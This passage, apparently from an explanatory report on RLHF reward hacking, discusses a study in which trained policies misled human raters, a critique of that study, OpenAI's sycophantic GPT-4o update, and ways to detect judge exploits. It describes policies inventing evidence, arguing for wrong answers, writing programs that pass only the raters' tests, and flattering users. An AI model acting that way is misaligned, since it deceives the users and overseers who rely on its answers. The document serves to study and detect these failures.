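The policies' actual accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than guessing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting model's, so they hadn't become careless. The trained policy had learned to argue consistently for wrong answers and to invent evidence that sounded relevant. Its programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters wrote. In one case, the starting model's program failed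 the rater's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, while the trained policy's program passed every test the rater tried but only 27% of the benchmark's.

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questions whether normal RLHF would produce such a policy. They examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the stories, and that the policy was given only a short opening excerpt. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, training can increase the reward only by making answers sound better.

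Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again in the new setup, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning better than it explains the original decline. They didn't repeat the other story experiment, the programming experiment or the human ratings.

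Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that truncation is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. That is a fair description of some labeling work, but the original paper didn't mention either choice, and readers assumed its setup was ordinary.

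The human results still hold for the policies that people judged. Raters accepted more wrong answers after training, and they had the stories that the reward models lacked. The critique makes it less clear how often RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. The risk should be greatest on tasks where labelers can't check the answer, because their labels train the reward model to favor answers that look right.

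### The GPT-4o update

Users can also like a model for the wrong reasons, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which had passed OpenAI's checks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes, including a reward based on user ratings, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

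None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers had doubts, mostly about tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against favorable results from offline evaluations and an A/B test, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

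This is the developer's own account, written a week after the release, and it gives no figures for any of the tests. It also leaves out how often expert testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved. OpenAI promised in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to let more users test models before release, which would help mainly if those users explain what they dislike.

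If testers vaguely suspect that a model flatters users, the team can run specific tests that don't depend on whether anyone enjoyed the conversation. It can present the same flawed business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the assessments. It can also have a user insist on a wrong answer to a factual question and count how often the model agrees.

### Checks that don't depend on the verdict

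Reading answers is the easiest check, and it exposed the exploit that GPT-4.1 and the gold judge had missed. A random sample of 100 answers will almost certainly include an exploit that the policy uses on 5% of prompts, but has a 37% chance of missing one used on 1%. The team should also read the answers that won most clearly, where exploits are more likely to appear. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers can be fooled by convincing errors, as their raters were, so reading works best against crude exploits.

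To catch convincing errors, a team can include 200 questions with known answers among its test prompts and have the judge grade the responses without seeing the key. Suppose S gets 90 wrong and the judge accepts 36 of them, or 40%. The trained policy P gets 80 wrong, and the judge accepts 56, or 70%. P is slightly more accurate, but the judge accepts its wrong answers much more often. The 30-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The judge's verdicts on questions without a key then deserve much less trust. Finding no difference wouldn't show that those verdicts are reliable, since a policy may not mislead the judge in math but still exploit it in creative writing.

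The accuracy figures have to come from held-out questions, with the sampling settings that users will get. In Wang's runs with the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, accuracy on training samples rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. After 50 steps, accuracy on held-out questions had risen 13 points with random sampling, but less than half a point when the policy always chose its most likely next word. Training had mostly made the policy's random samples more like the answers it already gave without random sampling. Policies also changed how they presented their final answers during training, so the program that matches answers to the key needs checking on late checkpoints.

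The same method works for people. Mixing questions with known answers into a human evaluation shows whether raters accept more of P's wrong answers than of S's. Suppose both models are right half the time, and raters accept 80% of right answers from either. If they also accept 47% of S's wrong answers and 70% of P's, as in the story experiment with the general reward model, they approve about 63% of S's answers and 75% of P's, even though the models are equally accurate.

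For questions without an answer key, a team can give specialists a sample of pairs that ordinary raters have already judged, along with sources, tools and as much time as they need. If P wins 60% of the quick verdicts but only 48% of the careful ones on the same pairs, its lead probably comes from answers that look better than they are. Careful work helps with such tasks, as the correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit.

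A sudden gain late in training is also worth examining. Each reward for an exploit makes the policy use it more often, which earns more rewards, so a trick that is rare for hundreds of steps can spread quickly. Real skills may also appear suddenly, so the jump alone doesn't show that the policy has found an exploit. The team can compare answers from just before and just after the jump, and check whether accuracy on questions with known answers rose at the same time. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the scores rose fastest after step 700, so an evaluation that stopped at step 600 would have missed most of the rise.
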